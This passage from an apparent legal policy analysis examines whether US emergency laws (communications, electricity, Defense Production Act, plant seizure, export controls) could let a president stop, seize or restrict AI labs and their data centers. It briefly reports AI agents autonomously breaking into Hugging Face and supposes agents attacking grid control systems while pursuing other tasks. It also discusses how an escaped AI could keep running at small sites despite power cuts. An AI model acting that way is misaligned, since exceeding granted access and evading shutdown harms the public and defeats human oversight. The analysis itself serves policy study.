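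The government would very probably lose if it claimed that Section 706 covers a cluster used only for training. Its best argument would be that the cluster literally fits the definition of wire communication, because thousands of chips exchange signals over cables throughout a training run, and each signal has a point of origin and a point of reception. But on that reading the wiring inside an elevator would be wire communication too. Section 152 of Title 47 also says that the Communications Act applies to "interstate and foreign communication", and signals that never leave a building are not interstate or foreign. The government's position improves if a lab splits one training run between sites in two states, because Section 706 covers the fiber between them. Closing that link could interrupt the run even if the government took no action against the chips.

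**A chatbot's servers** are the hardest case. When a user in Ohio types a question and a server in Oregon answers it, writing crosses state lines by wire in both directions, and the statute lists "receipt" of communications as an example of what it covers. The lab would reply that a telegraph office receives messages on behalf of other people, while a chatbot is one end of the conversation, and that a bank doesn't become a telephone facility by taking orders over the phone.

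The lab's argument is stronger than the government's for the accelerators that generate answers. It is weaker for the servers that handle logins and relay messages, and it also weakens if the product lets users message one another. The government would also have to overcome the major questions doctrine, since it would be claiming control over the country's data centers.

### What the 2025 broadband ruling changes

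In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It held that broadband is an "information service" and not a "telecommunications service", so the FCC can't regulate providers as common carriers. The FCC had adopted the stricter telecommunications classification in 2015 and dropped it in 2018 (court opinion republished by Carolina Academic Press, 2020), then restored it in 2024.

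The ruling weakens the president's power to give priority orders. He can give them only to carriers, and broadband companies now have a good argument that they are not carriers when they provide internet access. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who has worked at the FCC, warns in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* that a president could use priority orders to slow down hostile platforms and the data centers behind them. The ruling makes that less likely. It also narrows the president's power to amend FCC rules, because subsection (g) bars him from making any change that the FCC could not lawfully make itself.

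Section 706's closure clause, which is distinct from government control, requires wire communication and does not depend on whether a service is classified as an information service. An AI lab might argue that a chatbot falls outside section 706 because it is even more clearly an information service than broadband is. A chatbot does fit that category more clearly, since the Act's definition includes "generating" and "transforming" information, but a service can be both an information service and wire communication. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire. It won anyway because, as the telecommunications scholar Frieden notes, the FCC lacked direct authority to impose carrier-style duties on it.

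Opderbeck worried that net neutrality rules might also give the president emergency powers over the internet. Those rules are gone, which mostly removes that basis for the powers, but the definition of wire communication remains. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* interprets the closure power as covering internet networks, which seems correct for the cables and exchanges that carry the traffic.

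### Closing the connection instead of the data center

A president might be able to take a chatbot offline by closing the fiber links to its servers, without having to prove that the servers themselves are a communications facility. Customers would lose access within minutes, although the AI chips would keep running.

Closing a data center's network connections would be a crude method, because hospitals and banks may use the same cables. Officials would also have to find and close every connection, and a large data center usually has several. This would do little against a lab that is only training a model, since a cluster at a single site can keep running without outside customers. Nor would it give the government any computing capacity. To get that, the government would need control of the machines themselves, and its reading of the statute is weakest on that point.

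It is less clear whether the president could order something milder. In 2010 a Senate committee thought he could use section 706 to shut down a network, but doubted that he could order one particular piece of malicious traffic to be blocked or give instructions to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. The law review article *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) quotes the committee's report. Fahy had interpreted the president's power more broadly in 1941, when he concluded that the power to take over a radio station included the power to stop individual messages.

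Fahy's reasoning works for a cable that a government department already controls, since whoever runs a line can filter it. It is much less convincing as a basis for ordering a private lab to cut off one customer or refuse certain questions. The committee's doubt about companies outside the communications sector also applies to most AI labs.

### What counts as a threat of war

The Act doesn't define "war" or "threat of war", and Congress does not have to declare war for section 706 to apply. Conaty points out that FCC rules don't clarify the terms, because they define a wartime emergency as one that permits the use of section 706.

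Actual fighting would be enough to justify a proclamation under section 706. *How Data Centers Can Prep For Legal Challenges Amid War* (Jones, Robinson and Gordon 2026) discussed in March 2026 what the war between Iran, the United States and Israel meant for data center owners. A president could have proclaimed a state of war because of that conflict, though none of the public accounts mentions a proclamation under section 706. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would also clearly qualify. A foreign intelligence service breaking into American power stations would be a less clear case. An attack by a criminal gang should not qualify, however much damage it did. Nor should the risk that a lab's own model might escape its control, unless officials could link that risk to a hostile state.

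A company that received an order could sue, but it would have trouble challenging the president's finding. The main precedent is *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), which arose from Wilson's takeover. The Supreme Court treated the complaint as one about "a mere excess or abuse of discretion" and held that judges could not review it. In a case about the undersea cables, a federal court in New York likewise declined to inquire into the president's specific purposes.

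Congress had declared war in 1917 and nobody disputed that the country was at war, so Conaty overstates *Dakota Central* in reading it to give the president vast authority to define war. A court could follow the decision and still reject a president's claim of a threat of war if the threat was plainly invented. It would do so reluctantly, though, because the president would say his evidence was secret.

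Under the same decision, unless the proclamation was absurd, a data center owner would do better to argue that the statute doesn't cover its facility than to challenge the proclamation. The Court distinguished misusing a power from lacking it, and whether a training cluster is a facility for wire communication is a question of whether the government has the power at all. Judges can answer that by reading the statute, without second-guessing intelligence reports.

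### What Congress would learn, and when the power ends

Section 706 does not require regular reports. The president must certify compensation to Congress when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not have to explain a closure to Congress.

A president who relied on a declared national emergency to close radio stations would owe Congress the usual reports under the National Emergencies Act. The Code of Federal Regulations also ties the priority power to instructions issued under that Act. But the Act's reporting duties begin when the president declares a national emergency or Congress declares war. A president who proclaimed only a threat of war could argue that neither had happened, and that he owed Congress no reports about the wire facilities he closed.

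The president would also have a lot of influence over how long the wire power lasted, because the section does not specify who decides that a threat of war has ended. After the Second World War, Congress passed a law that set the end of the war, for the purposes of this section, at July 25, 1947, almost two years after Japan surrendered. A threat of war does not end with a surrender, so a president could keep a closure order in force for as long as he maintained that the threat continued.

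Congress meant the concurrent resolution to protect it against this, but such resolutions are now constitutionally doubtful, so a president might refuse to obey one. The Act also provides that if one part of it is invalid, the rest stays in force, so if a court struck down Congress's right to end the wire power early, the president would probably still have the power to close facilities.

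## Emergency orders over the electricity that data centers use

A cluster that only trains models needs electricity to run, even if it has no outside customers. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts. Officials can change a data center's electricity supply without claiming authority over computing. An emergency order under the electricity laws normally goes to a utility, a power plant owner or a grid operator (the organization that balances supply and demand across a region), so a data center may lose or keep its power without receiving an order itself. Since January 2026, however, the Energy Department has also issued orders covering backup generators at data centers.

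### What the energy secretary can order

The main power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a*, it applies during a war or whenever the government determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The energy secretary makes that determination, and the president does not have to declare a national emergency or sign anything.

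The secretary may then require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity would best meet the emergency. The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing first. If the companies can't agree on who pays, the department sets the terms after a hearing, which it may hold once the order is in effect.

The statute's 90-day limit covers only orders that may conflict with environmental law, such as an order for a coal plant to exceed its pollution permit. The secretary can renew such an order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he finds necessary, after consulting the relevant environmental agency. The statute sets no fixed limit on how long other orders can last.

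The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026. The shortest order allowed some Texas plants to exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The longest series kept two coal units in Virginia available for almost 21 months. Officials had used the power about once a year, but 23 of the 39 events began in 2025 or 2026.

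### The coal plant cases

Part of the increase comes from orders that stop old power plants from closing. The J.H. Campbell plant, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in Michigan, was due to shut on May 31, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026). Eight days before the planned closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available. The law review article *The President and the Power Grid* calls Wright's order unprecedented, noting that state and federal regulators had already found that the plant was not needed.

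The department's broader argument relies heavily on AI's demand for electricity. In July 2025 it projected that electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 from data centers. It estimated that if plants closed as planned, the country would be short of power for 817 hours a year instead of about eight. The department acknowledged that grid operators would not let demand grow that far, so the figure is better read as a measure of how many data centers the grid could not serve.

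On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down a Campbell order 3-0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The Congressional Research Service explains that the court limited section 202(c) to threats to the grid that the department itself must deal with at once. A planned retirement did not qualify. The court wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that the statute does not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

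Wright kept issuing orders after the ruling. He renewed one for a plant in Washington State the same day, and on November 13 he issued a seventh for Campbell, which runs until February 12, 2027. Campbell's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). If anything, these orders help data centers by adding to the electricity supply. But they show that the department is willing to repeat an order after a court has rejected its reasoning.

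### Backup generators at data centers

On January 22, 2026, with a winter storm approaching, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The Department of Energy estimated in *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Only part of that belongs to data centers.

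The first three orders followed within four days. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) confirms that the Texas order covered data centers, and the other two used the same language.

| Grid operator | Area | In effect (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Most of Texas | January 24 to 27 |
| PJM | All or part of 13 states, and Washington, D.C. | January 26 to 31, then extended to February 2 |
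| Duke Energy | Parts of North and South Carolina | January 26 to 30 |

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07*, for example, allowed Duke to tell data centers to run their generators, but only as a last resort, when Duke was about to cut off customers or had begun to. The data centers then had to comply, even if that broke an emissions permit. Duke had to tell the department within a day which generators it had used. The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, military sites and 911 call centers. Its instructions didn't specify a number of megawatts.

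The order directed both Duke and the "backup generation resources" to comply, so it bound the data centers as well as the utility. A data center owner might object that it isn't in the electricity business, and that although the Code of Federal Regulations applies section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates generating facilities, it describes a corporate entity as a "utility". This isn't a strong argument, because the statute lets the secretary require generation without limiting who must provide it.

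A data center that follows such an order can keep computing on its own power, which leaves more electricity on the grid for homes. The main drawbacks are the fuel required and the risk of losing power. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would use about 168,000 gallons a day, and if a generator failed, the site might have no other backup. The Duke order did not rule out recovering costs through electricity rates.

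It is unclear how often grid operators have used this authority. The American Public Power Association (2026) writes that backup generators did run in Florida in February, when three more orders were in force. The Department of Energy issued further orders for heat waves from May onward. The latest order listed in its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) covered PJM from October 13 to 16. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) described the approach as novel in January, but within a few months it had become standard preparation for bad weather.

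### Grid security orders

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, lets the energy secretary order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1* defines this as a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that seriously affects that reliability, or an imminent danger of one.

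These orders can go to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center connected to the high-voltage grid could well count as a user. A data center on local distribution lines would have a better argument that it doesn't, because the definition of critical electric infrastructure covers only the bulk-power system.

An order lasts at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it, but only if the president states in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed. Keeping a data center under such an order for 60 days would require four presidential determinations, whereas one order under section 202(c) could last 90 days without any. The president must also promptly explain each determination to the responsible congressional committees, a duty with no counterpart in section 202(c).

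### The energy emergency and the money behind it

Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14156. He found that the country's "insufficient energy production, transportation, refining, and generation" threatened its economy and security. Wright's order to Duke quotes this finding only as background, because sections 202(c) and 215A set their own conditions for emergency orders. The Senate declined to end the energy emergency in 2025, but ending it would have left every order described above in force.

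The emergency matters more for spending under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defense. These offers are voluntary, so a utility that dislikes the terms can turn down the money.

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases and subsidies. They dealt with the grid, coal, natural gas, petroleum and large energy projects in general. The grid determination covers transformers, substations and high-voltage equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, Trump found that shortages of these parts harm national defense, that industry cannot fix the shortages without help, and that section 303 offers the most "cost-effective, expedient, and practical"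 solution. Joe Biden had made a similar finding about transformers in 2022.

Before using section 303, the government must normally notify the congressional committees that oversee the DPA of the shortage it wants to address. If support for one shortage exceeds $50 million, the government must notify them again and also needs an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president can waive some of these requirements during a national emergency, and the energy emergency would qualify. The administration could also argue that Congress has already approved the spending, since a July 2025 budget law set aside $1 billion for the DPA.

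By late October 2026 the department had announced up to $592 million for four programs, according to figures in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

| Project | Maximum announced |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
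| Constitution Pipeline for natural gas, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These amounts are announced limits, so actual payments may be lower. Little of the money addresses the shortage of grid equipment. The power lines should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, enough for roughly 200,000 accelerators, but the export terminal doesn't help American data centers. *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (Northey and Marshall, 2026) quotes an energy industry official who said the determinations looked like a case of "don't let a good crisis go to waste".

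### Whether the government could cut off one AI company

Section 202(c) is a poor basis for cutting off a particular company, because it lets the secretary require electricity to be supplied and does not mention withholding it. The government would reply that when power is short, ordering a utility to deliver it to hospitals and homes necessarily leaves less for someone else. That argument is reasonable in a real shortage. But the Congressional Research Service found no order on the department's website that had even told a power plant to reduce its output, and an order to cut off a customer would be at least as novel.

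The government would also have to explain why it chose that company. Suppose a utility is 200 megawatts short and serves four data centers that each use 200 megawatts and have different owners. Shutting one down would cover the shortage, but so would taking 50 megawatts from each. Section 202(g) calls for rules under which utilities treat everyone they serve "without undue prejudice or disadvantage" in a shortage. Those rules bind utilities, not the secretary, but a judge would probably ask why he had ordered something a utility could not have chosen to do itself. An order to cut power to all large data centers before any homes would be much easier to defend.

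Without an electricity shortage, the order should fail in court. After the Campbell ruling, officials who wanted to stop a training run because they thought the model was dangerous would need to show an immediate risk to the grid. If the lab had recently quarreled with the White House, its lawyers would also argue retaliation, an argument that persuaded the district court in Anthropic's case.

Section 215A gives the government a better argument in a narrow set of cases. If foreign hackers hijacked a lab's AI agents and used them to attack the control systems of power plants from a data center in Virginia, the president could identify a grid security emergency, and the secretary could order the data center, as a user of the grid, to disconnect the machines involved. That order would fit the statute well, but it would be harder to justify if the agents had attacked the grid on their own while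 pursuing some other task, because the statute requires a "malicious act" and the lab could argue that nobody had intended harm. An order to shut down the lab's other data centers would be even harder to justify, unless the attack was likely to spread to them.

Cutting power to a data center might do little to stop an AI lab. A data center that loses its grid connection can run on its own generators until the fuel runs out, and some sites have their own power plants. Most frontier labs also use several sites. Where a lab rents its capacity, the outage would also affect the cloud provider's other customers in the same building, and could shut down a hospital's records system, for example.

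A lab that lost power could not count on a quick ruling. The D.C. Circuit decided the Campbell case almost 16 months after the first order, when the plant was already under its sixth. To save a training run, the lab would need a judge to suspend the order within days.

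## Could the president take over or shut down an AI company?

An order cutting off a lab's electricity can interrupt its work, but the owner stays in charge and can start again when the power returns. Two old statutes go further and let the government take possession of a factory, but no emergency statute plainly lets it stop a company from training AI models.

### Laws that let the government take possession of a plant

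The Defense Production Act (DPA) would once have been the obvious law to use for taking over an AI company. Its requisition power covered materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and has renewed the rest of the act many times without restoring it.

Two seizure laws remain. Under both, the president must first order something the military needs, and may take the plant only if the company does not deliver. The president can use the first, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. § 3816), without a war or a declared emergency. The second is the armed forces' industrial mobilization law (10 U.S.C. § 4882), which older articles call section 2538, its number until Congress reorganized Title 10 in a 2021 law.

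| | 50 U.S.C. 3816 | 10 U.S.C. 4882 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president decides that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | War, or imminent war |
| What he may order | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program | Necessary products or materials |
| When he may take the plant | The company refuses the order or fails to fill it properly | The company refuses to put the order first, make what it specifies, or charge a reasonable price |
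| Role of Congress | Notice and a 60-day wait for orders above $25 million | None |
| Payment | Fair rent | Fair rent |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison and a $50,000 fine | Three years in prison and a fine |

The 60-day wait makes section 18 a poor tool for a crisis. At $25,000 each, 1,000 accelerators would reach the $25 million threshold, so almost any order large enough to justify a seizure would have to go to the armed services committees first. Long recesses don't count toward the 60 days. The section also lets either house veto the order, which is almost certainly invalid after *INS v. Chadha*, but the notice and waiting requirements probably survive.

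Section 4882 has no waiting period and requires no presidential proclamation. The 2026 war with Iran probably met the section's trigger while the fighting lasted. The war strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026), but Trump responded by using the DPA.

In September 1918, the War Department used a 1916 law, the forerunner of section 4882, to take over the Smith & Wesson arms factory in Massachusetts after the company rejected a labor board's ruling. There is no well-known case of a president seizing a plant under section 18. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers conceded that he had not met that section's conditions. George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18 in January 1991, days before the air war against Iraq began.

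### Whether a data center is a plant

If TSMC refused a wartime order to make military chips at its Arizona site, section 4882 would fit the case well, because a chip factory is plainly a plant.

Data centers are a harder case because Section 18 covers any "plant, mine, or other facility", but only if it can produce "articles or materials". Computing time is a service, and neither seizure law mentions services, although the DPA does. Model weights may not be articles either. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things, which excluded digital files sent over the internet. The government would reply that the case was about imports and that a file delivered on a drive is a material thing. It could also point out that Nvidia calls data centers "AI factories".

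The government also has a helpful precedent from the Second World War. In December 1944 Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Army to seize property of the retailer Montgomery Ward under a law that allowed seizure of plants equipped for manufacture or production. A district judge ruled that a retailer produced nothing. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court never settled the question because the government had returned the property. If running a department store counts as production, training a model could too. But judges now read statutes more literally, and I doubt many would follow that decision today.

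Section 18 has another gap when a lab rents its computing capacity, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the lab refused an order, the section would let the president take a facility "of such person", but the data center belongs to a cloud provider that hasn't refused an order. The president could send the provider a separate order, but the provider could avoid a seizure by obeying under protest.

Section 4882 gives the government more power than the DPA in one respect, because it covers products "capable of being produced" by a company as well as those it usually makes. James Baker objected to using the DPA for unfamiliar products because Congress had not clearly authorized it. Congress has clearly authorized it for wartime orders under section 4882. If a court accepted that a model is a product, the government could take over the plant of a lab that refused to retrain its model.

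### Staff, know-how and weights

Neither law makes anyone work for the government. A seized lab would depend on its staff even more than the telephone system did when Woodrow Wilson took it over. Its researchers could resign, and competitors would be eager to hire them. Some are foreign nationals, whom officials might want to exclude for security reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that controls on foreign staff could shut out the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

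The weights are easier to take, because officials who controlled a data center could copy them if they also had the encryption keys. The lab could then seek compensation for far more than rent, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The copied model would keep working without the people who built it, but the government would struggle to train a successor without their help.

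### A president orders large training runs to stop

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. Half of American adults now want AI development paused, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026). Trump has said that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warn that nobody has tested those laws on frontier models, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports.

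Suppose a president responds to the break-in by ordering every American company to stop training runs above 10²⁶ operations. He could declare a national emergency the same day, but he would still need a statute that authorizes the order.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an American company's own AI agents don't meet that requirement. The president could cite the risk that foreign hackers will steal the agents, but that would justify restricting foreigners better than it would justify halting domestic training. AEI, a conservative think tank, also points to the Berman Amendments, which exempt communications and informational materials from IEEPA, as an obstacle to shutting down computer programs.

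The Defense Production Act is designed to direct supply. The Mercatus Center quotes its aim of making critical technology available "when needed to meet defense requirements", and a ban on training would make it less available. The Commerce Department can order a company to stop production to relieve a shortage, but the break-in did not cause one. The seizure laws are also poorly suited to stopping training, since they let the government run a plant only to produce what it has ordered.

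Section 706 requires a proclaimed threat of war, and it probably doesn't cover a cluster used only for training. The electricity laws require a threat to the grid. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system quickly. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If the companies involved won't act, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route.

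The order would therefore probably fail, and AEI thinks Congress would have to pass a new law. The order also might not stop the threat it was meant to address. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, so halting training would not have stopped them. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so it can run at many smaller, less visible sites.

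A president determined to stop training could try to do so indirectly, by placing DX-rated orders for so much computing capacity that the labs had little left, and using the machines to find and fix flaws in public software. The labs would call this a pretext, but each order might look valid on its own. The expense would be a more reliable limit than that objection. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, renting the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using in December 2025 would cost about $2.5 billion a month.

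### The letter that took two models offline

The government came closest to shutting down a frontier model when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without declaring an emergency. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

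The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

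The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order or its reasons, and that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

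The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

A similar letter could not directly stop a training run, because training a model inside the United States exports nothing, but it could disrupt the run by barring foreign staff from working on it. A lab might also hesitate to spend billions of dollars training a model that officials could take off the market at short notice.

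### Which laws support which demands

The table shows how the main laws apply to the six demands the government might make of an American AI company. "Clear" means the law's text plainly covers the demand when the law's conditions are met. "Arguable" means the government would have a case but might well lose.

| Demand | DPA | IEEPA (foreign dealings only) | Section 706 | Plant seizure laws | Export controls | Electricity laws |
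|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Clear | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Absent |
| Hand over capacity | Clear | Absent | Arguable | Arguable | Absent | Absent |
| Change a model | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable | Absent |
| Disclose information | Clear | Clear | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Absent |
| Stop work | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Arguable |
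| Surrender control | Absent | Absent | Arguable | Arguable | Absent | Absent |

No law clearly supports an order to stop work. Each arguable entry in that row depends on a condition such as a shortage, a foreign threat or a failing grid. A president's belief that a training run is dangerous does not, alone, satisfy any of them. Export controls count as arguable for changing a model because officials can make a license depend on changes, much as they lifted the June controls after Anthropic made commitments.

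### Using several powers together

A president who can't seize a lab might still decide which labs prosper. Suppose a cloud provider rents 200,000 accelerators to each of two labs. The Pentagon places a rated order with the first lab, whose owners support the president, for work that needs another 100,000. That lab must pass the rating on to the provider, which fills the order by taking 100,000 accelerators from the second lab. The first lab then has three times as many accelerators as the second, although no order named the second lab.

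Next, Commerce sends the second lab a letter that keeps its newest model off the market, while approved organizations continue to use it. The government did something similar on June 26, when it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 also favored organizations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, attributes that limited launch to pressure from the administration. The government can also use federal money to reward allies. Roll Call describes the energy projects that received DPA funds in 2026 as backed by Republicans.

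The second lab could challenge each order, but each might have a plausible defense purpose. Its best evidence of favoritism would be the pattern of orders across companies, which it might not see if the orders to other companies were secret.

Some researchers fear that such a concentration of AI could help a leader seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be autocrats have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace many of those people. One of their main concerns is that a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. A president could get much of that advantage through priority orders and access restrictions that look lawful.

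In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the US government is more likely to gain control of the labs gradually, through a growing set of policies, than by taking ownership. The de facto licensing that the Center for American Progress describes fits that prediction fairly well. So does Trump's June order on AI. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

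The government can also have good reasons to become more involved with AI companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. Amodei himself called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. Officials can guard a lab against Chinese spies without planning a coup, but they would learn a lot about how to control the lab.

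Resistance from companies, courts and staff is the safeguard people usually cite against a seizure of power, and it is most likely when the demand is obvious, as it would be if soldiers arrived at a lab or officials asked its researchers to build a model loyal to the president. An engineer at a cloud provider who moves 100,000 accelerators from one customer to another to fill a rated order may not know there is a reason to resist. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and suffered considerable harm as a result. But in June it obeyed the Commerce letter within hours, and the government lifted the controls before any court had struck them down.

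## Challenging an emergency order in court

A company that receives an emergency order can obey it, obey under protest while it sues, or refuse. It should first ask the official to name the statute in writing, to find out whether this is a legal order or only a request, which it can decline without penalty.

| Response | If a court upholds the order | If a court strikes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | No penalty | The company has lost capacity or sales, and the government may say it consented |
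| Comply under protest | No penalty | The same losses, but a stronger claim for any compensation |
| Refuse | Prosecution or civil penalties, and probably a court order to comply | Usually no penalty, but months of legal risk |

The maximum prison term for refusing to comply with an order is one year under the Defense Production Act (DPA) and 20 years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Both penalties apply only to willful violations, but a lawyer's opinion that the order is invalid may not help much. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that people who know what the law requires can act willfully even if they sincerely believe it is unconstitutional.

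Most companies should therefore comply under protest and sue at once, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do if it received a DPA order. The main exception is an order to hand over model weights. A court can't undo the copying, so the company should try to get a ruling before the deadline.

### How quickly a judge can act

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the government if the harm would otherwise come first. The restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days. To get one, the company must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that money can't repair, and that this harm outweighs the public interest in letting the emergency order stand. A preliminary injunction, which has a similar test, can then protect the company until the case ends.

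| Case | Government acts | First ruling on urgent relief | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | April 8 | April 9: refused | June 2: the companies win |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | February 27 | March 26: granted | August 27: Anthropic wins |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, 2026 | March 3 | April 8: refused | September 25: Anthropic loses |

Even a fast lawsuit may not block an emergency order before the government lifts it. Anthropic got its California injunction 17 days after it sued. If it had challenged the Commerce Department's June letter the day after receiving it, and the judge had ruled just as quickly, the injunction would have come on June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls.

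War makes urgent relief harder to get. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, even though it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Clearinghouse court-case database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a conflict.

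A company also can't count on a competitor's lawsuit to protect it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

### Whether any law authorizes the order

The strongest ground for challenging an emergency order is usually that no statute authorizes it, because the government can't fix that defect by documenting its decision better. The next strongest is that the government didn't make the required findings, followed by claims that it skipped required procedures and that it retaliated for speech. A claim that the government took property without compensation comes last, since it normally leads to payment and leaves the order in force.

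The leading case on presidential authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A judge refused to issue a restraining order the next day. Three weeks later, another judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court suspended it within hours.

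The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for the companies. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Truman's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep factories running at home.

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories by what Congress has done.

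| What Congress has done | President's power | An order to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest | A rated order for cloud time under the DPA |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain: a "zone of twilight" | The government's likely description of a halt to large training runs |
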